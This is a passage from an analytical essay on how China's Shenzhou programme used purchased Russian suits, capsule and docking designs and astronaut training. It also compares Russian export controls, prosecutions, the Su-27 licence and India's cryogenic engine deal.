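China used very similar equipment for its first docking, on Shenzhou 8 in November 2011. The journalist Stephen Clark (2011), in *Chinese docking system based on Russian design*, describes a ring that extended about a foot in front of the spacecraft and twelve pins that locked the joint. A 2016 Chinese space-industry standard sets out tests for an androgynous mechanism with inward-turned guide plates, the arrangement that Energia introduced with the APAS-89. Specialists working on an international docking standard also noticed the Chinese unit's similar geometry (*International Docking Systems Standard Status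 and Prospects*). China had a practical reason to stay close to the original, since it said the system would let Shenzhou dock with the International Space Station if invited.

The Chinese unit therefore kept the main geometry and working principle of the APAS-89. It is unclear how much its internal parts differ, so "modified" is a safer label than "copied".

It is also unclear how much China learned from buying a mechanism, because Syromyatnikov had described the 1975 design in *Docking System of Androgynous and Peripheral Type*, a paper held by NASA that covers the structure of the main assemblies and how their parts move. Chinese researchers certainly had to analyse the mechanism for themselves. *Operation Analysis of the Differential Electro-Mechanical Attenuation Mechanism in Space Docking*, a Chinese paper apparently from 1999, examines the part of APAS that absorbs the shock of contact.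 It reports that the researchers had "basically" worked out how this part operates, and calls it a key technology that China must master. As with the dismantled Sokol, this suggests that they were working without full Russian drawings.

China replaced the sensors. Instead of Kurs, Shenzhou 8 used a combination of radar, laser and optical sensors that, according to Spaceflight101, was developed in China and does not fly on Soyuz. Ground controllers first steered the spacecraft through five manoeuvres. It made radio contact with its target from about 30 miles away, and its own computers then handled the final approach, which took about two and a half hours. Hu (2013), in *The Shenzhou Manned Spacecraft Rendezvous and Docking Guidance, Navigation and Control Design*, describes the same division between ground control at long range and automatic control closer in. Cameras show the crew the target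 during docking, as a periscope does on Soyuz.

Official Chinese accounts present this as wholly domestic work. Science and Technology Daily's *China's Space Rendezvous and Docking Tech Evolution* (2025) traces it to the control engineer Wu Hongxin, whose team started "from scratch" under a research programme the government approved in the 1980s. That may well be true of the early work, which came before any reported purchase, but it doesn't rule out a later look at Russian equipment. The newspaper also has an obvious interest in national achievement. Chinese specialists were still studying the Russian approach in 2011, when Zhu Renzhang and colleagues published a long review of Soviet and Russian docking, including Kurs.

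### Astronaut training

The training produced results sooner than the hardware. Wu Jie and Li Qinglong were teaching China's astronauts by 1999, two years after their course at Star City. China selected twelve more pilots to join them in its first group. In 2003 Oberg reported that the two men were directing the training programme. Neither made the first flight that October, so their main value to the programme up to then was as teachers.

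The terms "copied" and "replaced" don't fit training well. The two men could pass on what they remembered and adapt it to a different spacecraft, and outsiders can't easily tell how much they changed, though the training facilities provide some evidence. Croog found that China's simulators and other facilities, including a pool 23 metres across and 10 metres deep for practising spacewalks, were very similar to Russia's. Some of the similarity may come from the task, since underwater spacewalk training requires a large pool. Russian help also continued after the 1990s, with advisers taking part in training for the 2008 spacewalk and giving technical assistance during the mission.

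### The spacewalk suit, a second round

In 2004 China went back to Zvezda, the maker of the Sokol, for a much more complicated product, the Orlan spacewalk suit. China and Russia had discussed a sale in the 1990s but could not agree on payment. China's original plan put the first docking before the first spacewalk and called for a spacewalk suit by 2010. But the docking mechanism had fallen behind, and officials did not want to go about five years without a crewed flight after Shenzhou 6, so they moved the spacewalk forward to Shenzhou 7, before full-scale development of a Chinese suit had begun.

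This time they did agree. The three flight suits were a model called the Orlan-M. According to Go Taikonauts!, China also bought two suits for training on the ground, four for the pool, and four sets of equipment to connect a suit to the cabin. Chinese engineers supplied the power and communications systems for the flight and ground suits. Croog lists the connecting equipment as "four sets of docking systems", probably a mistranslation. Some of the reports that China bought a docking system in the 1990s also passed through translation, so they may contain similar errors.

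Institute 507 lobbied for a Chinese suit instead of a Russian one for China's first spacewalk. In July 2004 the planners agreed, kept the Russian Orlan as a backup and postponed the flight from 2007 to 2008. The engineers again started from the Russian design, but they now wanted obvious differences, inside and out. One designer recalled being embarrassed when people mocked the cabin suit for looking like the Sokol. President Hu Jintao named the new suit Feitian, "flying in space", in July 2006, when it was still far from finished. The factory delivered the rigid torso shells in February 2008, and they passed qualification that August, a month before launch.

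The Feitian keeps the Orlan's general construction, with a solid torso, flexible limbs and a hatch in the back for entry. Leroy Chiao, an American astronaut who saw the suit in China, found its controls, pressure regulators, hatch latch and connectors similar to the Orlan's. The electronics changed most, with digital data systems, a new chest display and a different type of radio link. The Feitian also has a wider visor, softer elbow and knee joints, and a rotating knob instead of a sliding handle for temperature. But it supports a spacewalk of only four or five hours, compared with eight for the Orlan-M.

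Croog's comparison needs some care because it rests on video from the spacewalk and on news reports. For example, Croog assumes that the Feitian works at the Orlan's 5.7 pounds per square inch because the two suits look alike, so the matching figure is not evidence that they are similar. *Suits For Shenzhou* (Jones, 2008) needs the same care. It draws on film of astronauts training in a pool and calls their "Chinese-built" suits "dead ringers" for the Orlan, but China had bought four Orlan pool suits, and the film may have shown those.

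On 27 September 2008 Zhai Zhigang spent a little under twenty minutes outside Shenzhou 7 in a Feitian suit. Liu Boming supported him from the airless orbital module in an Orlan. Seradata's *China admits use of Russian Orlan suit for Shenzhou-7 spacewalk* (2008) records that the programme's chief designer, Zhou Jianping, had announced the Orlan's use in advance. The planners had settled on the Feitian only after chamber tests between April and June of that year. Because both suits were on board, and the Orlan had been in reserve until so late, it made sense for the spacecraft's connections to fit either. Chiao assumed for this reason that the connections were identical to the Russian ones. Some of the Feitian's resemblance to the Orlan may therefore come from the need to fit the same connections.

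The Feitian, like the docking system, is a modified Russian design. In both cases, Chinese engineers kept the proven mechanical design and added their own electronics. One plausible reason is that the originals were old. The Orlan-M dates from the 1970s and 1980s, and electronics had since advanced much further than hatches or latches.

### How long each item took

The lags below run from the reported purchase to the first flight on which the Chinese system performed its function. For the suit, the capsule and life support, this is the first flight with a person on board. The training lag runs from the end of the course to the first report of the trainees working as instructors.

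| Item | Acquired | First operational use | Lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin pressure suit | April 1992 | October 2003 | 11.5 years | Copied, with small changes |
| Re-entry capsule | 1995, or after April 1996 | October 2003 | 7 to 8.5 years | Modified: same form, enlarged |
| Life support | 1995 or later | October 2003 | Up to 8.5 years | Unclear |
| Docking mechanism | 1995 or later | November 2011 | Up to 16.5 years | Modified; close to the APAS-89 |
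| Rendezvous sensors | After April 1996, if at all | November 2011 | Up to 15.5 years | Replaced |
| Astronaut training | 1996 to 1997 | By 1999 | 2 years at most | Taught to new trainees |
| Spacewalk suit | April 2004 | September 2008 | 4.5 years | Orlan used; Feitian modified from it |

These figures are a poor measure of technical difficulty, because China did not need every item at once. The cabin suit was ready before Shenzhou 1 flew in November 1999, at most about seven and a half years after the purchase, but the rest of the programme was not ready for a crew for another four years. The capsule first flew on that uncrewed mission, so its lag to first flight was at most about four and a half years.

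The docking equipment went unused the longest because China had nothing to dock with until it launched its first target, the small laboratory Tiangong-1, five weeks before Shenzhou 8 reached it. *The Development History and Application Status of China's Manned Spacecraft Docking Mechanism* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2013) places docking in the second phase of the programme, after the first crewed flights.

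The missing target explains only part of the delay. The docking mechanism was already late in 2004, when planners concluded that a docking mission would not be feasible until around 2010. Prototypes still failed to separate in the last vacuum test before the flight. China also had little reason to launch a target before the mechanism was ready. The original plan put docking before the spacewalk and called for a spacewalk suit by 2010, so the planners had presumably hoped to dock before then. If so, technical trouble caused a few years of the delay, and the order of the programme caused most of the rest.

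The two suits are a better test of how fast the engineers could work, because the same institute started both from a finished Zvezda product. The cabin suit took up to seven and a half years to qualify. The Feitian, though more complicated, took about four years from the decision to build it. Go Taikonauts! attributes the faster pace to experience with the first suit and to advances in Chinese manufacturing. The deadline probably mattered too, since the Feitian was assigned to a scheduled flight, while no astronaut was waiting for the cabin suit in the 1990s.

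## What did China have to work out for itself, and why was buying hardware not enough?

China had to work out how to make the parts of a spacecraft function together, and how to launch, track and rescue a crew with the rockets, ships and territory it had. The Russian purchases apparently did little to solve its worst problems before the first crewed flight, which were with parachutes, engines, wiring and the shell that covers the spacecraft during launch. The purchases were useful mainly because Chinese engineers already had enough experience to learn from them. They probably saved some time, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

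### Eleven years from approval to a crewed flight

In August 1992, a central committee of experts approved a plan for two uncrewed flights and one crewed flight before 2002, according to *중국의 유인우주선 개발과 향후 전망*, a South Korean survey of the programme (Lee Chun-keun, 2004). The first launch was to come in 1998 if possible and in 1999 at the latest. China launched the first flight about six weeks before the end of 1999, but it needed four uncrewed flights instead of two and did not launch a crew until October 2003.

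A parachute drop test failed in late 1994, and the engineers did not get the whole recovery system working until 1995. The first fairing, the shell that covers the spacecraft during launch, was overweight in 1997 and failed several opening tests in 1998. The fairing also carries four lattice-like wings that keep the spacecraft stable if it has to escape from a failing rocket. In an interview that Oberg quotes, Huang Chunping, who managed the launch vehicle, called these wings the hardest part of the escape system. The Russians wanted $10 million for advice on them, and Huang said his engineers solved the problem on their own. An escape test from the launch pad succeeded in October 1998.

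By 1997 the capsule was eighteen months behind schedule, and opponents of the programme tried again to have it cancelled. The rocket would be ready in time, so they proposed using it to launch a satellite, but no satellite was available. Kulacki and Lewis recount that a proposal for an uncrewed lunar launch also reached the State Council, but Zhu Rongji thought a hasty change was too risky. The remaining option was to convert a capsule that engineers had built to test electrical systems on the ground.

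Even a converted capsule needed engines, which an academy in Shanghai was responsible for. When Shen Rongjun, a general who helped run the programme, visited in December 1997, he found that the academy could not finish its normal engine tests in time for the 1999 deadline. He warned the staff that missing it would put the whole project in serious trouble. They agreed to a shortened test programme that fell well below the usual requirements, and the project's leaders approved it in January 1998. The resulting Shenzhou 1 had only eight of the thirteen planned subsystems. It had fixed solar cells instead of unfolding panels, and it never changed its orbit after separating from the rocket.

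In August 1999 an instrument in the converted capsule failed, and then a gyroscope stuck. The engineers were reluctant to open the bottom of the capsule because they might do more damage than the faulty instrument would. When they opened it, they found a wiring fault that had caused the instrument failure and would also have ruined the mission. The repair took a month. Shenzhou 1 flew in November, but the first attempt to send the command for the braking engines failed. Controllers had five minutes to try again from a ship, and the second attempt worked.

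Accounts of the next landing, in January 2001, conflict. CERNET's *Spaceship returns to earth safely* (2001) reported that Shenzhou 2 had "soft-landed", but China released no pictures of the capsule. Flight International cited unofficial reports that a connection on the single parachute had broken, causing a hard landing with minimal damage. The magazine later wrote that both of the first two capsules had ended up on their sides, badly damaged. Yang Liwei said in 2017 that the parachute had failed to deploy, and the programme has since treated the mission as a failure. The extent of the damage is uncertain, but the landing system almost certainly failed. Wade had suggested in 1999 that China might have received complete landing systems from Russia. The failures of 1994 and 2001 make that less likely, though they don't rule it out.

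Shenzhou 3's upright landing in 2002 restored enough confidence for engineers to think one more air-drop test would be enough. That October, planners approved a first crewed mission of three days with two astronauts. They later cut it to one astronaut for one day, after the loss of the American shuttle Columbia, a Soyuz landing 400 kilometres off target, a fatal rocket explosion in Brazil and the SARS epidemic in Beijing.

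### What the programme cost

By the time Yang landed, the government had allocated 18 billion yuan, about $2.2 billion, for the crewed program, according to Xinhua's *Manned space program costs China 18 billion yuan* (2003). That was a little over half of what NASA spent on the space shuttle in a single year, by Oberg's comparison. The Russian cabin suit reportedly cost $50,000 and the launch-escape motor $800,000. Even if the capsule and the other equipment cost millions, China spent far more on its own work than on anything it bought.

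People's Daily's *China spends RMB 18 bln on manned spaceflight project* (2004) reports a speech in which a manager at the main space contractor broke down the spending. About 8 billion yuan went on facilities, including parts of the launch centre, the astronaut training centre and the control centre in Beijing. The other 10 billion went on the spacecraft, the rocket and the programme's other major systems. The article says the four uncrewed flights cost 900 million yuan in total, but another Chinese report of the speech says they cost 900 million each, which is more plausible because the manager put a single crewed launch at about 1 billion. Huanqiu's *周建平称中国载人航天20年花费不及美国1年投入* (2011) gives a total of about 20 billion yuan up to the second crewed flight in 2005, which is consistent with these figures.

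Lee counts 110 institutes and companies working directly on the programme and about 3,000 other organisations supporting it, from shipbuilders to textile makers. China Brief puts the number of people involved at several hundred thousand. These figures probably include many people who worked on the programme only part of the time. Johnson-Freese (2004), in *Space Wei Qi*, notes that the main contractor alone had more than 150,000 employees, and that Chinese state companies kept surplus staff to avoid unemployment. A leaner organisation might have needed fewer people, but it would still have had to coordinate rockets, spacecraft, medicine, tracking and recovery.

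Russia had no ready solution to sell for some of these problems. Soyuz climbs mostly over land, but a Chinese crew whose rocket failed late in the ascent could come down anywhere along 5,200 kilometres of ocean. For its first crewed flight, the United States stationed three aircraft carriers, 21 other ships and 126 aircraft at possible landing sites, and China had nothing like that fleet. Bao and Su (2012), in *The Selection and Construction in Aerospace Engineering Innovation*, describe how Wang Yongzhi, the programme's chief designer, solved this. Shenzhou carries about a tonne of fuel for its return to Earth. In an emergency, its computer would use that fuel to steer towards one of three smaller stretches of sea where rescuers were waiting. The designers calculated a 96% chance of reaching one of them, so six ships and a few helicopters would be enough. China also built its own tracking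 ships and a ground station in Namibia, because the commands for landing had to reach the spacecraft over the South Atlantic.

### What a finished object leaves out

Buyers of a capsule can examine its shape and materials, but they don't get its makers' reasons for choosing them, a record of what failed or the skill to build another. Some of this knowledge is in drawings and test reports that the seller keeps, and the rest is tacit.

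Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974) followed British laboratories as they tried to copy a new type of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970, and published articles described it. Collins found that no laboratory got one working from the articles alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with someone who had built a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff changing jobs. Information from someone who had never built one was not enough, and even contact with a builder did not guarantee success.

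In later work Collins traced part of the trouble to a wire in the laser that had to be short. The first builders did not know that its length mattered, so they could not tell anyone. Laboratories that closely copied the layout of a working laser got the short wire without knowing why they needed it. A copier can therefore reproduce features that the original makers could not have explained, provided the copier changes nothing important. This may be one reason to reproduce a pressure suit almost stitch for stitch. China gave up this advantage when it made its capsule 13% larger than the Russian one. A bigger and heavier capsule puts different loads on its parachutes and landing engines, so its designers cannot assume that the original dimensions are still safe.

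Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi extended the argument to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who described spending years learning from experienced colleagues and relying heavily on judgement to decide when to trust a computer model. They also studied countries that built the bomb later. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but it did not test its own version until 1949, four years after the first American test. This delay is weaker evidence than the interviews, because the Soviet Union also had to build the industry to produce plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped designing and testing weapons, the skill could fade and a later generation would partly have to reinvent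 it.

China avoided some of that loss when it abandoned Shuguang, because the space-medicine institute founded in 1968 survived. Lee says the institute helped Shenzhou substantially.

In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm's absorptive capacity, its ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use, depends largely on what the firm already knows. Research therefore produces new results and also keeps a firm able to understand other people's. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail even to notice what it is missing. Their evidence, the research spending of American manufacturers, fits the theory but doesn't measure learning directly. Applying the theory to a state programme goes beyond that evidence, though it is a natural extension.

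Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli went further in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), arguing that advanced weapons have become much harder to imitate since the late nineteenth century. A modern fighter aircraft has so many interacting parts that a small flaw in one can spoil the performance of others, and the skill to prevent this builds up inside particular organisations. They contrasted Imperial Germany's quick success in building battleships to match Britain's Dreadnought of 1906 with China's long struggle to match the American F-22 fighter despite extensive espionage.

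Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied in the same journal. The argument's main weakness is that it treats falling short of the F-22 as failing to compete, when a state can threaten an opponent's aircraft with missiles or with a fighter that is good enough for its own purposes. A slow imitator may also succeed eventually. Two cases are also weak evidence for a trend of more than a century. Germany in 1906 had shipyards and steelworks close to Britain's standard, while China began far behind in jet engines, which could explain much of the difference in speed. Gilli and Gilli can fairly answer that starting points matter more as weapons become more complex, but two cases are too few to separate the effect of complexity from that of the starting point.

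China's success with Shenzhou is a poor test of their claim that the most advanced weapons are very hard to copy. China was imitating a 1960s design that Russia had improved for decades, and it needed a spacecraft that worked rather than one that outperformed a rival's.

### Why China could use fragments

China's most important asset was a rocket powerful enough to launch a crewed spacecraft. According to Bao and Su, its rockets could lift about 2.5 tonnes into low orbit in the mid-1980s, so a complete Soyuz of about seven tonnes would have been no use to China without a foreign launcher. To win a contract to launch American-built satellites for Australia, Wang Yongzhi, who then ran the academy that built the rockets, backed a version with four extra boosters strapped to its sides. This rocket, the Long March 2E, could lift 9.2 tonnes. The academy borrowed 450 million yuan and had eighteen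 months to build it, and many senior experts expected failure. It flew successfully in July 1990. An upgraded version, with a design reliability of 97% instead of 91%, carried Shenzhou.

China also had experience returning spacecraft to Earth. *Development of China's Recoverable Satellites* (Wang Xiji, 1996) describes three successful models between 1975 and 1994. By Lee's count, China had launched seventeen recoverable satellites by 1996, and the largest weighed about three tonnes. This experience helped save the 1999 deadline. Two of Shenzhou's assistant designers, Wang Zhuang and Zhen Songhui, had turned ground-test capsules into flight capsules during the satellite programme, so they knew such a conversion could work.

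Wang Yongzhi went to Moscow in 1955 to study aircraft design at the Moscow Aviation Institute, switched to missiles in 1957 and graduated in 1961 with a thesis on an intercontinental missile. Soyuz first carried a crew six years later, so he could not have learned the spacecraft's design as a student. But he knew the language and how Soviet engineers worked, and Kulacki and Lewis write that he kept close ties with his former teacher Mishin, of the Soyuz bureau. Collins found that this sort of contact matters, though there is no record of what Mishin told Wang. Bao and Su describe Wang choosing the Soyuz-TM as the design to surpass.

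The theory of absorptive capacity fits these facts, but test failures alone are weak evidence for it, because organisations with all the relevant know-how also have them. The pilot of the first crewed Soyuz flight died in 1967 when its parachutes failed. The theory also predicts that China should have done best where it had related experience, and broadly it did. The engineers who had made the Shuguang suit understood the Sokol, while the docking mechanism, for which China had no comparable background, was still failing tests shortly before its first flight. However, these dates also depend on the order in which the programme took up each task. A better test would be a country that bought similar hardware but did not already have rockets, satellites or trained engineers, as China did. No such country appears in the accounts of these sales.

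### How much time did the purchases save?

To judge how much Russia's sales mattered, we need to estimate when China would have launched its first astronaut with the same money, rockets, engineers and published information about Soyuz, but without buying Russian hardware or training after 1991. Much of what people call Russian help would still have been available. Johnson-Freese is right that China built on proven Russian designs instead of starting from scratch, but the general layout of Soyuz was public knowledge. Chinese planners could also study the order in which the Soviet Union and the United States had developed human spaceflight, and Lee says they used this to skip several steps.

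The suit and the training are the best evidence that Russian help saved China a lot of work. An institute with a working Sokol did not have to discover how to make a simple suit reliable, and two men who had completed the full Russian course could start teaching almost at once. The Chinese state magazine that described the cooperation in 2002 called Russia's experience "enlightenment" for China. A short conversation or a look inside a capsule can also prevent a year of work on a bad idea, and photographs and budgets would not show that.

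There is also good evidence that buying technology saved China little. China had chosen three modules and begun its parachute tests before the reported purchase of the capsule. Oberg, who readily points out copying, judged that on most systems the Chinese studied earlier work and then designed their own flight hardware. Wang went further and said that nobody would sell China such advanced technology at any price. He had an interest in crediting his own team, and China did buy some technology. But the troubles of 1997 to 1999 support a milder version of his claim, since most of them were in Chinese engines, wiring and fairings.

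Saving time on one part also brings the first flight forward only if the rest of the programme would otherwise have had to wait for that part. The cabin suit was ready in 1999, so even if the institute had needed about four more years to develop it without the Sokol, Yang's flight would not have been delayed. Yang entered the training centre in January 1998. If he took the 49-month course Lee describes, he would have finished in early 2002, some twenty months before he flew, so starting somewhat later might not have delayed the flight either. The capsule, however, was holding up the whole programme in 1997, so any help with it would have brought the first flight forward, but the purchased shell's contribution is the least documented part of the story.

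These margins are rough. Without the Sokol, the institute might have moved staff from its life-support work to the suit. China might also have flown on the same date with a less reliable suit, in which case the purchase reduced the risk to the crew but saved no time.

The purchases probably brought China's first crewed flight forward only modestly, while saving more work on the suit and the training than the date of that flight would suggest. A firm estimate of the time saved would require the programme's internal schedules, the delivery date and condition of each item, and some idea of how long the same work takes without help. The schedules and delivery details are not public. The obvious comparison for unaided work is the American Mercury programme, which went from approval in 1958 to an astronaut in orbit in 1962 without foreign hardware, but Mercury had a far smaller, one-person capsule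 and the urgency of a race with the Soviet Union.

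## How much control did the seller keep, and did formal licences or refusals do better?

Russia kept very little control over what China did with its purchases. It asked more for a working Soyuz than China would pay, sold a capsule without most of its equipment and set a high price on advice, but China still flew a crew. In other deals, a formal licence and a refusal had mixed results. The licence, for the Su-27 fighter, promised Russia far more money and kept China dependent on Russian parts for about a decade. India needed twenty years to fly its own version of a rocket engine after Russia refused to hand over the technology. But Russia refused only under American sanctions, and other problems also slowed India.

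### What Russia withheld

As far as anyone has reported, Russia never banned the sale of a complete Soyuz. By Oberg's account, Russia asked too high a price, which suggests that the sellers cared about money at least as much as secrecy. The capsule China bought instead showed its shape and structure but few of its working systems. This may have delayed China, since Chinese landing systems later failed in tests and probably in flight. However, Shenzhou's capsule is larger than the Russian one, so Chinese engineers would have had to design and test their own parachutes even with a full Russian set to study.

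A seller can also protect its best work by selling only old models. The Sokol design was about twenty years old when China bought one, but the Soyuz-TM was still in service and the APAS-89 docking mechanism was only a few years old, so Russia doesn't seem to have followed this policy consistently. Age was weak protection anyway, because China wanted working equipment and an old, proven design met that need.

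The highest price Russia is known to have asked in these dealings was $10 million, for advice on the lattice wings of the escape system. That is 200 times the reported price of a Sokol suit, but China could have afforded it, since it was less than half a percent of what the programme spent before its first crewed flight. A sensible buyer pays no more for advice than it would cost to find the answer alone, including the cost of any delay, and China's engineers evidently thought they could find it for less than Russia's price.

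The story depends on the account of Huang Chunping, the launch vehicle's manager, who had reason to praise his own team. The $10 million price may also have been a polite refusal instead of a serious offer. Either way, it didn't stop China, because experienced rocket engineers could solve this problem by testing.

### Why leverage fell after delivery

After taking the Sokol apart, Institute 507 could make its own suits for less than a third of the original's reported price, and Zvezda had nothing left to withhold. The course at Star City had a similar effect, because its two Chinese graduates could teach everyone else. A developer that has published a model's weights is in much the same position as Zvezda after the sale.

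Russia did keep a lead in products that China had not yet bought. This let Zvezda make a second sale in 2004, when China needed a spacewalk suit and could not be sure its own engineers would finish one in time. That advantage lasted about four years, until China's own Feitian suit flew.

Russia's poverty after 1991 weakened the sellers further. Oberg writes that the Russian space programme faded during the 1990s and kept what capabilities it had left only through massive commercial sales to Western customers. Russia scrapped its fleet of tracking ships to save money. A company in this position gets paid as soon as it sells, while any loss from a new Chinese competitor comes years later and falls mostly on other Russian companies and the state. The cash sale of one suit and Energia's private sale of a capsule fit this pattern, although the $10 million quote shows that poor sellers don't always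 sell cheaply.

### The prosecutions of Danilov and Reshetin

The Russian state turned to criminal law in the 2000s. In February 2001 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, arrested Valentin Danilov, who ran the thermophysics centre at Krasnoyarsk State Technical University. Physics Today's *Ailing Russian Scientist Jailed* describes a legal contract between the university and a Chinese company for a model to predict how the electromagnetic environment affects satellites. Times Higher Education valued the contract at 10 million roubles, then about £240,000. The FSB accused Danilov of treason and said the data would let China "significantly cut the amount of time and money" it spent on developing spacecraft.

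Danilov's defenders answered that the authorities had declassified this research in 1992 and that similar information was available in scientific journals. In December 2003 a jury agreed and acquitted him, in what Times Higher Education called the first jury trial in a Russian treason case. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict because inadmissible evidence had come up in court and the jury's deliberations had leaked. At a retrial in November 2004 Danilov was sentenced to 14 years, later cut to 13. *Danilov Conviction* (Lewis, 2004) cites a report that the court barred his lawyer from describing exactly what the Chinese had received. If so, outsiders can infer very little from the conviction about whether the material was secret. Danilov was still asking which state secret he had sold when he was released in November 2012, according to *Physicist Convicted of Spying for China Freed* (The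 Moscow Times, 2012).

Igor Reshetin headed TsNIIMash-Export, a company founded in 1991 to handle foreign contracts for one of Russia's main space research institutes. Police arrested him in October 2005 over a contract with the same Chinese company involved in Danilov's case. The Moscow Times' *Scientist Convicted of Selling Secrets* reports that a Moscow court sentenced him to eleven and a half years, and three colleagues to between five and eleven. The charges were illegally exporting controlled technology and, according to Space Daily, stealing 30 million roubles through bogus companies. The FSB said buyers could use the technology to make weapons of mass destruction.

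Reshetin's case was about export controls on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. KHPG's *No idea what it is, but eleven and a half years anyway* (2007) quotes Ludmila Alexeeva, a Russian human rights leader, who thought the FSB had stopped charging scientists with revealing state secrets because such charges were getting harder to prove. She said a range of experts had found no dual-use technology in what Reshetin supplied. Yury Ryzhov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, said specialists in gas dynamics had told the authorities that it contained no state secrets. Reshetin himself claimed that the Defence Ministry and the state arms exporter wanted to remove a competitor. His sentence later fell to seven years, and The Moscow Times' *Academic Jailed for Selling Technology to China Set Free* (2012) records his release in June 2012, four months early. China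 had asked Russia to reverse the sentence and offered to take him in.

None of these reports shows that Danilov's or Reshetin's contract contributed to Shenzhou. According to Times Higher Education, Danilov's customer was the Chinese Academy of Space Technology, which builds Shenzhou. But the academy also builds satellites, and his contract was about satellites. Reshetin's company reportedly specialised in space capsules, and Space Daily's *Court Extends Detention Of Russian Space Firm Chief* adds that Russian technology may have formed the basis of China's crewed programme, but it doesn't link the two. To show a link, someone would have to identify what Reshetin or Danilov delivered, establish that it arrived in time to affect the design, and find the part of Shenzhou that used it.

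The trials had obvious weaknesses as a means of control. They came too late to recover information that had already left Russia. They also targeted contracts that the defendants had signed openly through their institutions, while the reports mention no prosecution over the Sokol suit or the Soyuz capsule, which China certainly or very probably used. Long sentences may still deter other scientists from selling, but if declassified research can lead to a treason charge, they will also deter lawful work. Russia has continued to prosecute scientists in this way. The Moscow Times' *Russian Hypersonic Flight Scientist Jailed 15 Years for Treason* (2024) covers another scientist who said that his information was public. In May 2026, a court in Novosibirsk gave two more hypersonics researchers 12.5 years each, according to Meduza's *Russia sentences 2 hypersonic researchers to 12.5 years in prison*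 (2026).

### A formal licence: the Su-27 fighter

Russia did sell China a production licence in the 1990s, but it was for a fighter aircraft, the Su-27. China had bought about fifty finished Su-27s by 1996. Aviation Week's *Shenyang J-11/J-15/J-16* describes a 15-year licence, sold in 1995 for more than $2 billion, to build up to 200 more in Shenyang. FAS dates the agreement to February 1996, which may be when the two governments settled the details.

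The licence included terms of a kind that nobody has found for Soyuz. China could not re-export the aircraft. It was to pay $650 million for technical documents, about 13,000 times the reported price of the Sokol suit, and another $850 million for parts and equipment. According to The National Interest's *China Stole This Fighter From Russia*, Russia also insisted on making the engines and avionics (electronic systems) itself. This gave Russia continuing leverage, because China needed the engines to fly the aircraft. Workers in Shenyang assembled the first two aircraft, which China called the J-11, from Russian kits in December 1998.

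Estimates of how many of the 200 aircraft China assembled from Russian parts range from 95 to 105. The National Interest says China cancelled the remainder in 2004, complaining about the aircraft. domain-b's *AeroIndia 2009* (2009) says the contract ended in 2006, after the Russians discovered that China was developing its own version, the J-11B. Both may be right if China stopped ordering kits in 2004 and the contract formally ended in 2006. In that case, the power to cut off the kits gave Russia little leverage by 2006, because China no longer wanted them.

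In the J-11B, China replaced the parts Russia had tried to keep for itself. All-Aero's *Shenyang J-11* (2025), a page on an enthusiasts' site, lists Chinese engines and onboard systems, lighter materials that saved 700 kilograms, and the ability to carry Chinese weapons. But the programme was slow to succeed, and by early 2009 China had built six J-11Bs for testing and run into production problems.

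At an air show in India that year, Russian representatives said officially for the first time that China had copied the Su-27 unlawfully, according to the Polish magazine Altair. Mikhail Pogosyan, the head of the Sukhoi design bureau, said only that discussions with China were under way. Altair thought cheaper Chinese versions might flood the world market. The legal claim is hard to judge without the contract. A licence to assemble one model from Russian parts would not normally include the right to develop a new one on the same airframe, but the parties could have agreed otherwise. None of the accounts mentions a court ruling or any compensation.

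The licence did better than the piecemeal Soyuz sales in that Russia stood to earn far more money and kept some leverage through the engines for as long as China couldn't replace them. But China also learned much more from the licence, because workers who have assembled about a hundred aircraft with the designer's documents know a great deal about making them. In 1976 the Defense Science Board had ranked this combination of documents and production experience as the most effective form of transfer.

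Russia may not have expected the risk to materialise so soon. In 1995, the year Aviation Week gives for the licence, Gill and Kim argued in *China's Arms Acquisitions from Abroad* that China had spent more than 150 years importing weapons with only partial success in learning to make its own. A seller who read this could reasonably have expected to supply engines for a long time. But China's economy and industry were growing so fast that it would have been a mistake to assume the country would keep learning at its past rate.

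### A refusal under pressure: India's rocket engine

India offers the opposite case, in which the seller agreed to hand over know-how and then withdrew the offer. In January 1991 ISRO, India's space agency, signed a contract with the Soviet organisation Glavkosmos for cryogenic engines and the technology to make them. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which must be kept extremely cold but give a lot of thrust for their weight. India needed one for the top stage of a rocket to launch heavier communications satellites. Soviet designers had developed the engine in the 1960s for a Moon mission.

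The United States objected because the technology might help India build long-range missiles. The country belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 arrangement among states to limit exports of such technology. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) reports that the United States had changed its law in November 1990, two months before the deal, so that it could impose sanctions for breaches. It imposed them in May 1992. The State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) describes a two-year ban on US-licensed exports to Glavkosmos and ISRO, imports from them and US government contracts with them. The department offered to consider lifting the sanctions if the deal ended.

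President Boris Yeltsin told Glavkosmos to renegotiate. Kempton and Du Preez add in *Up in Arms* that Pakistan and China also pressed Yeltsin to cancel the sale, although China was starting to buy Russian space technology. Flight International reported in 1995 that the original deal covered two engines and the technology, and that American protests blocked it in 1993. Under the new terms, India would get seven flight engines and two mock-ups for ground tests, but not the technology.

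Some of the technology had already reached India. Frontline's *Russian route* (2014), the longest account of what followed, reports that ISRO's chairman, U. R. Rao, said India had received enough data and drawings to build its own engine by 1997. ISRO scientists privately told the magazine that it would take at least ten years. In April 1994, ISRO received approval for a project to reproduce the Russian stage. The first Indian engine burned for 13.7 seconds in February 2000 before a fire destroyed it. A ground test succeeded in 2002, and in November 2007 the complete stage ran for the twelve minutes a flight would need. On its first flight, in April 2010, the hydrogen pump malfunctioned and the engine could not produce enough thrust. Lok Sabha's *Cryogenic Technology* (2014), a statement to the Indian parliament, confirms that the first successful flight took place on 5 January 2014.

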